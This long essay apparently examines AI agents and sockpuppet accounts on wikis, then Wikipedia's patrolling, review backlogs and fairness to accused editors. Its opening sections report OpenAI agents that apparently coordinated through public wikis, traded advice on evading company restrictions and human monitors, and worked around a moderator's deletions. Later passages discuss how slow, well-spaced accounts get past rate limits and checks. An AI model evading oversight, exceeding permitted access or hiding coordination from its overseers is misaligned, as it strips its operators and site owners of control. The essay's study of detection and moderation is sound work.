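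OpenAI had given the agents research questions with time limits, some as short as 13 seconds. Later groups of agents got the same questions as earlier ones, so an agent that found an answer on the wiki could respond at once. The agents also swapped advice on evading OpenAI's restrictions and its human monitors. No one seems to have told them to do any of this. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the activity, thought it extremely unlikely that OpenAI had wanted it.

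The published counts differ mainly because they cover different things. According to Cornelißen, the researchers counted about 18,000 posts on six wikis between 11 May and 2 July, while Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone. The researchers' released data contain 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them from DseWiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) attributes all 18,000 posts to DseWiki, apparently by mistake, and reports that they carried 3,700 different names.

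Estimates of how long it lasted vary for a similar reason. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives these dates from the researchers' report:

- 11 May: agents make test edits on another wiki.
- 24 May: they start posting lists of links on DseWiki.
- 2 June: a moderator notices the spam and cleans it up.
- 16 June: activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
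- 19 June: agents respond to the moderator's deletions.
- 22 June: activity stops.
- 1–2 July: agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic.

The first test and the last burst were seven and a half weeks apart, which some reports round to two months. The activity on DseWiki lasted a little under six weeks, and most of it happened in a single week. During that week the agents made an edit about every 45 seconds, day and night.

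The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening but couldn't keep up, because at the peak about 400 new pages appeared for every 100 deleted. An agent noticed that the pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and posted a warning. Agents then began putting backup copies on pages whose names started with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last.

Few human vandals would have worked out the moderator's behaviour so quickly and told thousands of others about it. But the moderator could have defeated that trick by deleting in a different order. The agents had also explained the trick on a public page, where the moderator could read it.

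### Spam is easier to notice than its source

A moderator noticed the spam nine days after it began on DseWiki, but for three months nobody outside OpenAI worked out that AI agents were producing it or whose they were. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed the activity until late August. This can't be quite right, because the same article describes moderators deleting the agents' pages in June.

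Volunteers can delete a spam page without knowing its source, but on DseWiki, deleting pages didn't stop the agents from editing. The edits ended because someone stopped the agents, which only OpenAI could do.

The surge came two weeks after the moderator's first clean-up. If the moderator had known on 2 June that the spam came from OpenAI's agents, they could have complained to the company, which might have prevented most of the 13,000 edits. The company might also not have answered.

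About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", as Nolan reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). Such names alone prove very little about who ran the accounts, because a spammer can choose any name. The Next Web adds that public server logs pointed to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses but that also has many other customers.

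According to Nolan, the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses had looked at the wiki. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. Together, the names, the cloud service and the timing were strong circumstantial evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which the company later confirmed.

The researchers found the wiki while looking for traces of AI agents, after OpenAI disclosed in July that other agents of its own had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They asked a language model from a company other than OpenAI which kinds of old websites agents might be able to write to, then searched the most likely ones. According to medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026), the speed of the edits and the names revealed that the editors were agents.

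Neither clue would have helped detect a patient operator. Yet even this blatant activity stayed unexplained for a whole summer. A dormant wiki has few readers, and someone who sees only one odd page may take it for ordinary spam.

### From one wiki to many sites

The researchers published their data on 4 September, and within hours other people had used it to find more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which soon had a list of at least 14 sites.

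Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that investigators matched identical strings of data, similar usernames and interest in the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Some investigators also traced posts to IP addresses at Microsoft Azure. Their methods resemble those used in sockpuppet investigations.

The matching strings are particularly good evidence because, although many people may be interested in cancer rates, hardly anyone else would post the same fragments of data on several neglected websites at about the same time. A hoaxer could have copied the data once they became public, so the convincing matches are those in posts from before September. The matching worked so well partly because the agents had the same task and did not try to vary what they wrote.

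Satter and Seetharaman report that one investigator counted at least 10 affected sites, another counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23, though they could not check every claim. Most of the cases were small. Nolan reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) that a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher received close to 30 edits between May and July. A volunteer who saw only a few of those edits would have had little reason to suspect a swarm of agents.

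Investigators also found it easier to link the sites to each other than to a company. Axios reports that most of the new sites had not been traced to any company, because volunteers could read the posts but not see who was running the agents.

OpenAI first said it couldn't comment meaningfully on a report it hadn't reviewed, though it disputed that the activity amounted to hacking. It later called the affair the "wiki incident" and described it as misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions. Nolan reports that the company compared it to cases it had already disclosed and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. According to NDTV, OpenAI admitted that its agents had written to "several internet sites" and said it was "past time" to define when companies should disclose these incidents. It promised a framework within weeks.

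OpenAI did not say when it had found out. Reuters had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that company officials knew weeks before the story appeared and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived.

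Leitner told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not contacted him. He thought it wrong to blame the AI and held the people and organisations behind it responsible. On the day the story was published, he began requiring a password to edit DseWiki, which people can request from him. That will probably keep agents out, but it also ended 25 years in which any visiting developer could correct a page. Wikipedia could hardly do the same without giving up the way it recruits volunteers.

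### What Wikimedia found on its own sites

The reports about other websites prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own sites. On 5 October 2026 it announced that it had found activity by OpenAI's agents, and that most of that activity had little to do with the encyclopedia's text.

Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents had edited Wikipedia pages but the edits were not published. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, describes test edits in sandboxes, which are practice areas that ordinary readers don't see. The two reports are compatible, and neither describes false statements in articles.

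Other edits changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation called these edits potentially malicious and believed the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking service the foundation hosts. Some wrote notes there about their tasks, but the foundation found no sign that this had led to coordination like that seen on DseWiki.

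The agents read far more than they wrote. They sent millions of automated requests, downloaded millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May. None of the agents had gone through the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots.

The announcement came about five months after the outage, and the foundation's staff made the connection only after reading about agents on other sites. Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, said she was concerned about how difficult it had been to investigate the activity and attribute it to anyone. Her team could examine the servers directly, which volunteers can't do.

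Some of the evidence may also have been gone by then. CheckUser keeps records for only 90 days, so it would have deleted those of an edit made in May before the DseWiki story appeared in September. The foundation may have other logs, but its failure to find coordination is still weaker evidence about the spring than about the weeks just before the search.

OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment, according to Greig, so the foundation's attribution lacks the confirmation that the company gave for DseWiki. The foundation asked AI companies to at least make their agents easy for website owners to identify, so that the owners can choose how to deal with them. Such labels would have helped with these agents, but a dishonest operator would leave them off.

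### Only one real test of hidden personas

| Accounts | Did they pose as people? | Who noticed first | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich personas | Yes | Reddit removed some; researchers told the moderators | About four months, for the moderators |
| TomWikiAssist | Not once editors asked | Volunteers who review new articles | Less than a week |
| HermeneuticMind | Possibly | Wikipedia editors | Unknown |
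| DseWiki agents | Mostly not | A moderator | Nine days |
| Agents on Wikimedia's sites | No sign of it | Foundation staff | Up to about five months |

Volunteers were quickest to detect the most conspicuous agents. Neither the TomWikiAssist case nor the DseWiki case involved a serious attempt at disguise, so they are weak evidence that volunteers can generally recognise AI agents within days. TomWikiAssist told editors what it was as soon as they asked. The agents on the wikis left an average of about five posts under each name, so they hardly had to maintain a persona, let alone keep one consistent for a year.

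Detection was slow in the Wikimedia case for another reason. Test edits in a sandbox don't mislead readers or start arguments, so volunteers had little cause to look at them. The case is better evidence about server monitoring than about whether editors can recognize a false identity.

Only the Zurich accounts are known to have posed as people with invented lives, and the moderators didn't find them. That is a bad result for human moderation, but it may not apply to Wikipedia. A personal story can be persuasive on r/changemyview, where other users have no way to check it. It would count for little on Wikipedia, where other editors would still want to see the trade magazine even if Tarn62 claimed to have worked in the software industry for thirty years.

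In other respects, the experiment was easier for its operators than the marketing manager's task would be. Each account posted about 45 comments on average, over four months at most. Unlike the marketing manager's accounts, the researchers' accounts didn't need to support each other, because the researchers were testing whether a comment persuaded the person it addressed.

The researchers were also limited to the models of 2024 and early 2025. An operator in late 2026 has much better ones and can leave more of the work to them. It is unclear how much this would matter, because the older models already got past the moderators.

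The experiment came to light only because the team had to disclose it to the moderators afterwards. A public relations firm has no ethics board to require that. If the same people had run these 34 accounts for a client, Reddit might still have removed 21 of them, but the forum's users might still believe what the other 13 had posted.

A better test must deceive volunteers without wronging them. One reader of Retraction Watch suggested that researchers could ask a community in advance for permission to run some deceptive accounts, without saying which or when. The reader expected r/changemyview to refuse, and Wikipedia's editors might well refuse too. If they agreed, the researchers would need to count both the agents that editors caught and the real newcomers they wrongly accused, because editors who know about the test will probably suspect more real people.

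## Volunteer workload and the limits of scale

Editors who grow more suspicious also file more reports, which someone has to read. English Wikipedia can investigate carefully only because most bad edits never lead to an investigation. Software undoes many of them within seconds, and patrollers, who check new edits and new articles, undo many more. A polite AI agent that makes three tidy edits a day gets past nearly all of these checks, so the few people who investigate accounts have to catch it.

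### What happens before anyone opens a case

| Defence | What it mostly stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit filters | Edits that match a known pattern, such as a spammer's web address | A well-written sentence with a new source |
| ClueBot NG | Blatant vandalism | Anything less than blatant |
| Damage scores | Nothing directly, but they show patrollers where to look first | Edits that resemble ordinary good ones |
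| Patrollers | Visible errors, advertising, unsuitable new articles | A claim that looks fine until someone reads the source |
| Page protection | New and logged-out users on selected pages | Accounts that have waited and made enough edits |
| Limits on new accounts | Mass registration from one address, new articles by beginners | An operator who opens a few accounts and waits |

An edit filter is a rule that the software applies when someone saves an edit. It can refuse the edit, warn the editor, or log the edit for volunteers to review later. Filters work well against a campaign that repeats itself, but somebody has to notice the campaign before they can write the rule.

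The bot ClueBot NG uses machine learning to recognise and undo vandalism on Wikipedia. Its page, *User:ClueBot NG*, lists two volunteers as its operators and tells administrators how to switch it off by changing one page. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that by mid-2012 the bot was undoing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. The paper adds that such bots catch only the most egregious cases.

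In the first half of 2011, the anti-vandalism bot stopped working four times, for days or weeks each. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as natural experiments and found that the time it took to undo edits almost doubled. Editors undid a smaller share of edits while the bot was down, but undid the remaining bad ones later. This suggests that people and other programs can do the work of an anti-vandalism bot, but more slowly.

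This is reassuring only about edits that anyone can recognise as bad on sight. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Editors had added just over half of these before the retraction, and the median time to correct one was 3.68 years. Patrollers couldn't have caught those at first, because there was no retraction to find yet. But editors added another fifth after the retraction without warning readers, and a patroller who looked up the paper could have caught these at once.

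Patrollers can't read every edit, so software ranks edits for them. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a Wikimedia service that scored each new edit for how likely it was to be damaging. People were then saving about 290,000 edits a day across all the Wikipedias. At ten edits a minute, reading them all would take 483 hours a day. Reading only the tenth that a model rated most suspicious, which included nearly all the blatant vandalism, cut this to about 48 hours. At two hours each, that takes 24 volunteers instead of about 240.

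A reviewer who checks ten edits a minute has six seconds for each, which is enough to recognise a slur but not to open a source. At two minutes per edit, checking only the suspicious tenth would take 967 hours a day. That tenth might not include a calmly worded sentence about the software firm's awards. In tests on English Wikipedia, the model caught 55% of damaging edits at its default setting, and about a third of the edits it flagged were damaging. Its training data included edits by established editors, which the developers assumed to be good. An operator who had farmed an account for long enough could have supplied some of those edits.

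### Whom patrollers trust

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) measured how the scores changed patrollers' behaviour on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. The software put a coloured mark next to any edit whose score passed a threshold. Edits just above the threshold hardly differ from those just below it, so a sudden jump in reverts there is probably due to the mark.

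The jump was large. Around the lowest threshold, labelled "maybe damaging", editors undid fewer than 6% of unmarked edits within two days and about 17% of marked ones. The effect also depended on who had made the edit:

| Threshold and editor | Undone without a mark | Undone with a mark |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging, logged out | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging, logged out | 33.5% | 50.2% |
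| Likely damaging, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

At the lowest threshold, editors undid unmarked edits by logged-out people nearly three times as often as those by registered editors with similar scores. When edits were marked, they undid those by logged-out people only about a third more often. Patrollers had apparently been too trusting of registered accounts, a group that includes sockpuppets like Tarn62.

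The marks don't seem to have made patrollers careless. A third editor reversed about 3% of the reverts made to logged-out editors' work, which suggests that those reverts were mistakes. The rate was slightly lower when the edit had passed one of the two higher thresholds. This measure misses mistakes that no third editor noticed.

The results for user pages were less encouraging. At the lowest threshold, the mark raised the share of undone edits from 5.6% to 18.1% for registered editors without a user page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. People with user pages may have made better edits than their scores suggested, but a user page takes only a minute to create, and all 183 accounts that promoted David Woodard had one.

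### The newcomers who left

Fast patrolling has probably driven many good editors away from Wikipedia. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues asked raters to judge from newcomers' first edits whether they meant well. They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and hid the dates from the raters. The raters judged that about 80% of the newcomers in early 2006 meant well, and the share stayed roughly the same in later years.

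Established editors began treating well-meaning newcomers differently. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of these newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and didn't recover. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007.

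Well-meaning newcomers who were reverted in their first session had about 40% lower odds of staying. The odds were much lower still when the revert was made with a patrolling program, although that estimate was very imprecise. One reason may be that newcomers who asked what they had done wrong rarely got an answer. Users of Huggle, a program designed for judging edits as fast as possible, replied to 7% of the newcomers who started a discussion after a revert, while editors who reverted by hand replied to 56% in 2010.

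Wikipedia changed in other ways during those years, so the figures don't prove that reverts caused the decline. But *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) cites a later analysis of 740 wikis on Wikia, a commercial host now called Fandom, that found similar patterns.

AI agents make this trade-off worse because a curt automatic warning may drive a new human editor away for good, while an agent can apologise, adjust its next edit and carry on. If Wikipedia makes editing more unpleasant for every new account, agents may make up a larger share of the accounts that remain.

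### How many people do the work

English Wikipedia had about 66,000 active editors in an average month of 2019, according to Halfaker and Geiger. This figure and the 2007 peak may use different definitions of an active editor, so comparing them doesn't show that the community has grown. Few of these editors can decide a sockpuppet case. Mielinytė counted 909 administrators and 49 checkusers in 2023, and the number of administrators has since fallen 10% to 818. Editors often appointed 40 to 50 new administrators a month in 2005 and 2006, but only nine in the whole first half of 2012.

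Even these counts are higher than the number of people at work on a given day. According to figures from Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, one checkuser ran 14 checks in the six months to April 2024, while another ran 31 in November alone. Checkusers have other duties, and all are volunteers who may have jobs and families.

On one day in December 2025, the backlog held 80 unclosed entries, and 44% of them had a finished technical check and lacked only a decision. This suggests a shortage of people to decide cases, since more checkusers would not have shortened that part of the queue. It is unclear from a single day's count whether the backlog is growing, because a busy page may always have about 80 open entries.

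### When cases arrive faster than they close

Suppose a team of volunteers can close 100 cases a week. If 90 arrive, the team copes, although a few cases will be open at any time because some weeks are busier than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average number of open cases is:

open cases = arrivals / (capacity − arrivals)

With 90 arrivals a week, this gives 90 / 10, or 9 open cases. With 95 arrivals it gives 19, and with 99 it gives 99. The backlog therefore grows quickly even before the team reaches its limit.

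Above the limit, the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing. With 110 arrivals a week, the backlog grows by 10 cases a week and reaches 520 after a year. A new case then waits more than five weeks.

Evidence can also expire while a case waits, because CheckUser records are kept for only 90 days. A new case would wait longer than that once the backlog reached roughly 1,290 cases. The backlog would take two and a half years to reach that size at 110 new cases a week, but only six months at 150. Checkusers could run the check as soon as a report arrived and keep notes, but someone would still have to read the edits months later, and the accused accounts could keep editing in the meantime.

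False alarms can overload the same team even if the number of sockpuppets doesn't rise. Suppose the team has 100 hours a week and receives 90 well-founded cases, each of which takes an hour. If worried editors also file 40 mistaken reports a week, and each takes half an hour to dismiss, the total workload is 110 hours. The team then falls behind just as it did with 110 real cases.

Losing volunteers has the same effect. English Wikipedia has lost 10% of its administrators since 2023. If the team lost the same share of its capacity, it could close only 90 cases a week and would have no slack at the original 90 arrivals. This comparison may overstate the lost capacity, because some of the departed administrators were probably already inactive. But the remaining volunteers may also tire of a queue that never gets shorter.

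### Why review costs more than editing

Wikis have always relied on repairs taking less effort than damage. A vandal may spend five minutes writing an obscene paragraph, and a patroller can undo it with a click. But plausible edits by an AI agent cost more to check than to make. Fifty small edits cost the operator $8.75, at the 17.5 cents per edit estimated earlier. A volunteer who spends two minutes checking each of them needs 100 minutes, which is worth about $42 at $25 an hour.

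The operator's costs are higher if each account has its own internet connection. A month's connection at $30 plus fifty edits costs $38.75, nearly as much as the review. Sharing a connection keeps the accounts cheap, but one CheckUser search may then expose them all. Connection data are therefore worth collecting even if they seldom reveal a careful operator, because separate connections cost the operator money.

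Even if making an edit took as much effort as reviewing one, the operator would have the advantage, because he can buy more edits whenever he likes and Wikipedia can't buy more volunteers. He also doesn't need every account to survive. If each account independently has an 80% chance of being caught, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten gets through. His chances are worse if one caught account leads volunteers to the rest, which is the main reason to investigate accounts as groups.

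Deliberately overloading the investigators with accounts on separate connections would be fairly expensive for one operator. Twenty extra cases a week, at $38.75 each, would cost about $40,000 a year. But twenty marketing managers working independently, each promoting one firm, would have the same effect without intending it.

### Handling accounts in batches

Reading through forty accounts at an hour each takes a full working week. If a volunteer instead spends ten hours working out what the accounts have in common, then ten minutes checking each account for that pattern, the total is about 17 hours.

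Volunteers have already worked this way in large cases. They blocked the 381 Orangemoody accounts together, and stewards deleted 235 articles about Woodard after one editor had shown the pattern. Both cases were successes, and neither was compared with ordinary handling, so they can't be used to estimate how often batches go wrong.

When volunteers review accounts as a batch, one mistake about the group can become a mistake about every account in it. Suppose two of the forty accounts belong to newcomers who came to the article because they had read about the firm in a newspaper. A volunteer who read each account's edits for an hour might notice that these two had never vouched for the magazine, but could easily miss it in a ten-minute check. Batches work best when the shared evidence is rare and specific, such as the routine that all 183 Woodard accounts followed.

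### AI help for reviewers

A language model could collect diffs, put the edits of several accounts in chronological order, and point out where one account repeated another's claim. Volunteers would then spend their time judging the evidence instead of finding it. The best evidence that software can save this much work is Halfaker and Geiger's estimate of a tenfold reduction in the work of handling vandalism. Sockpuppet cases may benefit less, because someone still has to read the context before blocking a person.

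AI could also make reports easier to write, and the extra reports could use up the time it saves the team. Suppose AI doubles the team's capacity from 100 cases a week to 200, but new reports also double, from 110 to 220. The team would then fall behind by 20 cases a week instead of 10. Having to find eleven diffs is annoying, but it discourages people from reporting every editor they disagree with.

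Wikipedia's volunteers may not accept such tools if they have no say in adopting them. The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* (2025) describes the backlash when the Wikimedia Foundation tested AI-written article summaries without consulting volunteers. A tool that volunteers choose and can switch off, like ClueBot NG, would probably meet less resistance.

Another risk of relying on AI review is that it could stop without notice. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, has a language model write and maintain its entries. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, report that its review of edits stopped without any announcement. When ClueBot NG failed in 2011, patrollers did its work more slowly. If AI had done most of the reviewing for several years, too few experienced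 patrollers might be left to take over.

### Slowing accounts down

Rate limits restrict how many edits an account can make in a given time. They have little effect on honest newcomers, since hardly any beginner makes an edit every few seconds. They would also do little to stop agents that edit slowly, because a persona can make 1,000 edits a year with only about three a day.

A limit on posts per account might have failed even against the agents on DseWiki, because they left only about five posts under each account. A limit on new accounts from one internet address would have been more useful, if the agents shared addresses. It would inconvenience people who sign up together, such as a school class or the participants in a library's editing workshop.

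Stricter page protection is harder on people than on agents. English Wikipedia restricts editing on some disputed subjects to accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made 500 edits. At two minutes each, 500 small edits take a person nearly 17 hours. An agent could make them for about $88. The restriction still stops careless operators and people who want to change an article immediately, and it gives volunteers 500 edits to examine. But it also shuts out newcomers who know the subject well and have spotted an error.

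Wikis can also hold edits back until an experienced editor approves them. In 2009, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales urged English Wikipedia to do this for articles about living people, after vandals falsely reported the deaths of two senators. Readers don't see a bad edit while it waits. However, good edits wait too, and reviewers have to approve each one, which creates a second queue.

### The price of requiring accounts

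Some editors have long wanted everyone to register before editing. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) provides the best evidence on the effects of this requirement. It studied 136 Wikia wikis that suddenly began requiring accounts. It compared each wiki's activity in the eight weeks before and after the change, allowing for whether the wiki was already growing or shrinking.

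In a typical wiki, edits that other people later undid fell by 77%, from 44 a week to 10. The number of new contributors' accounts rose by 22%, from 6.6 a week to 8.1. But edits that nobody undid fell by 34%, from 617 a week to 409, so the wiki lost about six acceptable edits for every bad one it avoided. A stricter measure of quality, based on how long the added words survived, fell by 44%.

People who already had accounts also contributed less, although the change had not made anything harder for them. Their unreverted edits fell by about 37%. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that logged-out visitors' edits prompt regulars to improve or correct them.

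There are reasons to be cautious about applying this finding to Wikipedia. Most of the wikis were much smaller, many covered games or television, and their administrators had asked for the change or agreed to it. The study had no comparison group of similar wikis that kept open editing. The number of new contributors fell in 73 wikis and rose in 60, so large gains in some wikis may explain the average increase.

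In an experiment described on a Wikimedia research page, *Research:Value of IP Editing*, even asking people to register before they edited, without requiring it, lowered overall productivity by 25%. New registrations tripled, but fewer people finished their edits. Making it clearer that they could continue without an account reduced the loss to 15%.

Requiring registration isn't worth its drawbacks as a defence against sockpuppets, because it mainly stops people who would make a bad edit on impulse but won't bother to register. The marketing manager registered the accounts Harbourlight, Tarn62 and Okapi Jones without being asked, because a logged-out editor's opinion would have carried less weight.

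### Wikis with one moderator

Small wikis have fewer volunteers but also less vandalism. Halfaker and Geiger estimated that with machine scoring, one or two people could keep vandalism off a small Wikipedia in their spare time. But someone has to build a suitable model first, and in 2019 Halfaker and Geiger's service covered only 44 languages out of hundreds. Catching subtle edits also requires a reader who knows the language. The Wikipedia in Volapük, a constructed language, has nearly 59,000 articles, and it had 186 contributors in July 2014.

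Backlogs form much more easily at this scale. If a moderator has five free hours a week and each case takes an hour, a single operator who creates six accounts a week is enough to start one. DseWiki's only moderator fell behind even though deleting the agents' pages required no investigation.

Small communities do have one advantage, which is that new editors stand out. The moderator may know every regular and can start a conversation with the newcomer. But a community that badly wants new members has a reason not to look too closely, as when the Tumbuka Wikipedia's editor welcomed an account that had come to write about Woodard.

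Stewards and editors from other wikis can help by comparing accounts across languages, which is how the Woodard network was discovered. But they can't easily judge whether an article in Tumbuka is accurate, and the stewards have hundreds of wikis to look after.

The moderator can also close the wiki to strangers, as DseWiki's host did. But if the wiki gains only one good editor a year, closing it could keep out the next moderator. If the wiki stays open and its only moderator falls ill for two weeks, the effect is like ClueBot NG's outage in 2011, except that nobody else is there to undo bad edits.

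## Fair treatment of accused accounts

English Wikipedia's rules forbid volunteers from clearing the backlog of sockpuppet cases by blocking every reported account, because some of those accounts belong to people who have done nothing wrong. They are based on the assumption that a false accusation hurts the account holder, who can also learn from a warning and would mind losing the account. Even if none of this is true of an AI agent, it may all be true of the person who runs it.

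### The norms and the reasons for them

Editors should assume good faith, which means treating others as trying to help unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Wikipedia's blocking policy says that beginners' edits may look disruptive because beginners often don't know the site's conventions, and that a forceful response can put them off editing. According to Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet cases, reporters should try to assume good faith about all but the most obvious sockpuppets.

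Accusers need diffs, which show the specific changes an account made, and they should take them to the investigations page. Without these requirements, an editor losing an argument about a software firm could cast doubt on her opponents instead of answering them.

An administrator who is in doubt should consult colleagues rather than block. Blocks are meant to prevent harm, so administrators normally shouldn't impose one for misconduct that has clearly ended.

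Administrators must not block people with whom they are arguing about an article, because they judge their own opponents poorly. Checkusers must not investigate people with whom they are in dispute, for the same reason. In *Ruined temples for posterity to ponder over*, JPxG (2024) describes how a checkuser called TheresNoTime examined the connection data of an administrator, Lourdes, in 2022. TheresNoTime was already involved in the dispute that prompted the check, and lost access to the checkuser tool. A year later, Lourdes turned out to be a long-banned operator of sockpuppets. The check was still improper, because the rule would not protect anyone if a correct guess excused breaking it.

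Someone other than the blocking administrator must be able to review the evidence for a block. In 2007 an administrator called Durova blocked an account named "!!" as a sockpuppet and refused to publish her evidence, arguing that it would reveal her methods to sockpuppet operators. According to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2007), somebody leaked the evidence, and the Arbitration Committee and others thought it insufficient. Durova resigned as an administrator. Under the current blocking policy, administrators must be able to justify a block with evidence on Wikipedia that at least other administrators can see. They must pass more private evidence to the committee or to volunteers with special access, such as checkusers.

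A blocked editor can appeal, usually on their own talk page, and the administrator who imposed the block should not reject the appeal themselves. That administrator must also tell the editor clearly why they were blocked. A clear explanation is useful as well as fair. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019), a study of blocked Wikipedia editors, found a link between whether editors saw their block as justified and whether they later reformed, broke the rules again or left.

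### Where the accused is at a disadvantage

Sockpuppet investigations don't guarantee that accused editors will be told about the accusation, shown the evidence or allowed to respond before a decision. A court would normally do all three.

Reporters need not notify the accounts they accuse, and Wikipedia's essay on dealing with sockpuppets advises against notifying them in the vast majority of cases. This is probably partly because a guilty operator who is warned can change habits before anyone compares the accounts. Administrators may also give no warning before blocking an account used mainly for sockpuppetry. An innocent editor may therefore first learn of the case from the block notice.

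If a case depends on connection data, neither the accused nor most administrators can see that data. Those administrators must not overturn a block marked as a CheckUser block without consulting a checkuser. The secrecy protects other people who may have used the same address, but it means the accused must rebut a match without knowing which data matched.

An accused editor can't use CheckUser to prove their innocence either. Checkusers refuse such requests, and according to Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, the tool can't confirm with certainty that two accounts are unconnected. Suppose Okapi Jones had really been a stranger who liked the firm. A check showing a different phone and network would not have cleared her, so her best defence would have been to explain how she found the discussion and why she restored the paragraph.

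Doubt is a reason not to block an account, but once the account is blocked, other administrators usually respect the original decision if there is any doubt, according to Wikipedia's guideline on appealing a block. The guideline distinguishes appeals based on mistaken identity from appeals for clemency, in which the editor admits the misconduct and asks for a second chance. A common condition for unblocking is that the editor understands what they did wrong and promises not to do it again. An innocent editor can't honestly meet that condition, and may be tempted to confess because it seems the quickest way to get unblocked.

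Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's founders, makes a broader complaint in *End indefinite blocking*. He reports that nearly half of the blocks in a two-week period were indefinite, and calls the appeals process needlessly slow and ineffective. Editors banned him in 2026 for urging his followers on X to influence a Wikipedia discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that the first ban came before the required 72 hours of discussion had passed. The ban was lifted, then reinstated after the 72 hours were up.

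Sanger called the process a "kangaroo court" with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the 2026 guideline on AI text, replied that it was an open community discussion that Sanger had tried to frame as a trial. Both are partly right, since volunteers can't run a trial for every account, but an indefinite ban feels like a verdict to the person banned.

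### Mistakes that came to light

The clearest known mistake was to treat a shared IP address, together with a motive, as enough to identify a person. In November 2022 a checkuser found that someone who was harassing an editor without logging in had used an IP address that an administrator called Stephen had used before. His was the only registered account on that address, and he had quarrelled with the victim. Although Stephen had never used the harasser's device, the Arbitration Committee reviewed the findings, considered them sound and removed his administrator powers. It restored them about three weeks later, after concluding from his explanations that he was not the harasser. The checkuser's data may still have been accurate.

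Behavioural evidence failed in the case of Contribsx, the account whose block a former checkuser criticised on the Oxford Internet Institute's blog. An administrator blocked it in April 2015, claiming that it belonged to the British politician Grant Shapps or someone close to him. The Conversation's *Wikipedia sockpuppetry*, another posting of the same article, says that the two older accounts compared with Contribsx had made only 12 and 5 edits and had been inactive for five years. Channel 4 News' *Grant Shapps* reports that the case ended with no hard evidence against Shapps and with disciplinary action against the administrator. According to The Signpost, the press reported on 9 June that another administrator had unblocked the account. These outcomes did not establish who ran it.

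A reversed block can still harm an account's reputation, because it stays in the account's public log. In a 2007 case about the editor MatthewHoffman, an arbitrator proposed adding a note to his log to show that the blocks had been unjustified. Under the current policy, administrators can record an apology or admit a mistake in the log by imposing another, very short block.

A successful appeal doesn't prove innocence either. The Signpost (2008) describes the account Poetlister, which denied any connection to a group of sockpuppets that the Arbitration Committee had banned in 2007. Editors let it return a year later because they thought it had reformed. A later check suggested that its operator probably also controlled Cato, an account with administrator and CheckUser powers on another Wikimedia site, so the operator may have been able to see other people's connection data.

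### Why there is no error rate

Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Appeals* page has the most detailed figures on appeals. Between January 2021 and March 2024, the committee accepted 69 appeals and declined 547, so about 11% of decided appeals succeeded. Until February 2024, the overwhelming majority of appeals concerned CheckUser blocks.

The share of those blocks that were mistakes may be higher or lower than 11%. "Accepted" includes second chances for guilty editors and cases that the committee passed to the wider community. "Declined" includes appeals that editors withdrew or sent to the wrong place. The figures also leave out people who were wrongly blocked and never appealed.

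Two invented situations show how little the success rate reveals:

| For every 1,000 blocks | Many mistakes | Few mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people blocked | 100 | 5 |
| Innocent people who appeal | 20 | 3 |
| Innocent people who succeed | 12 | 2 |
| Guilty people who appeal | 100 | 117 |
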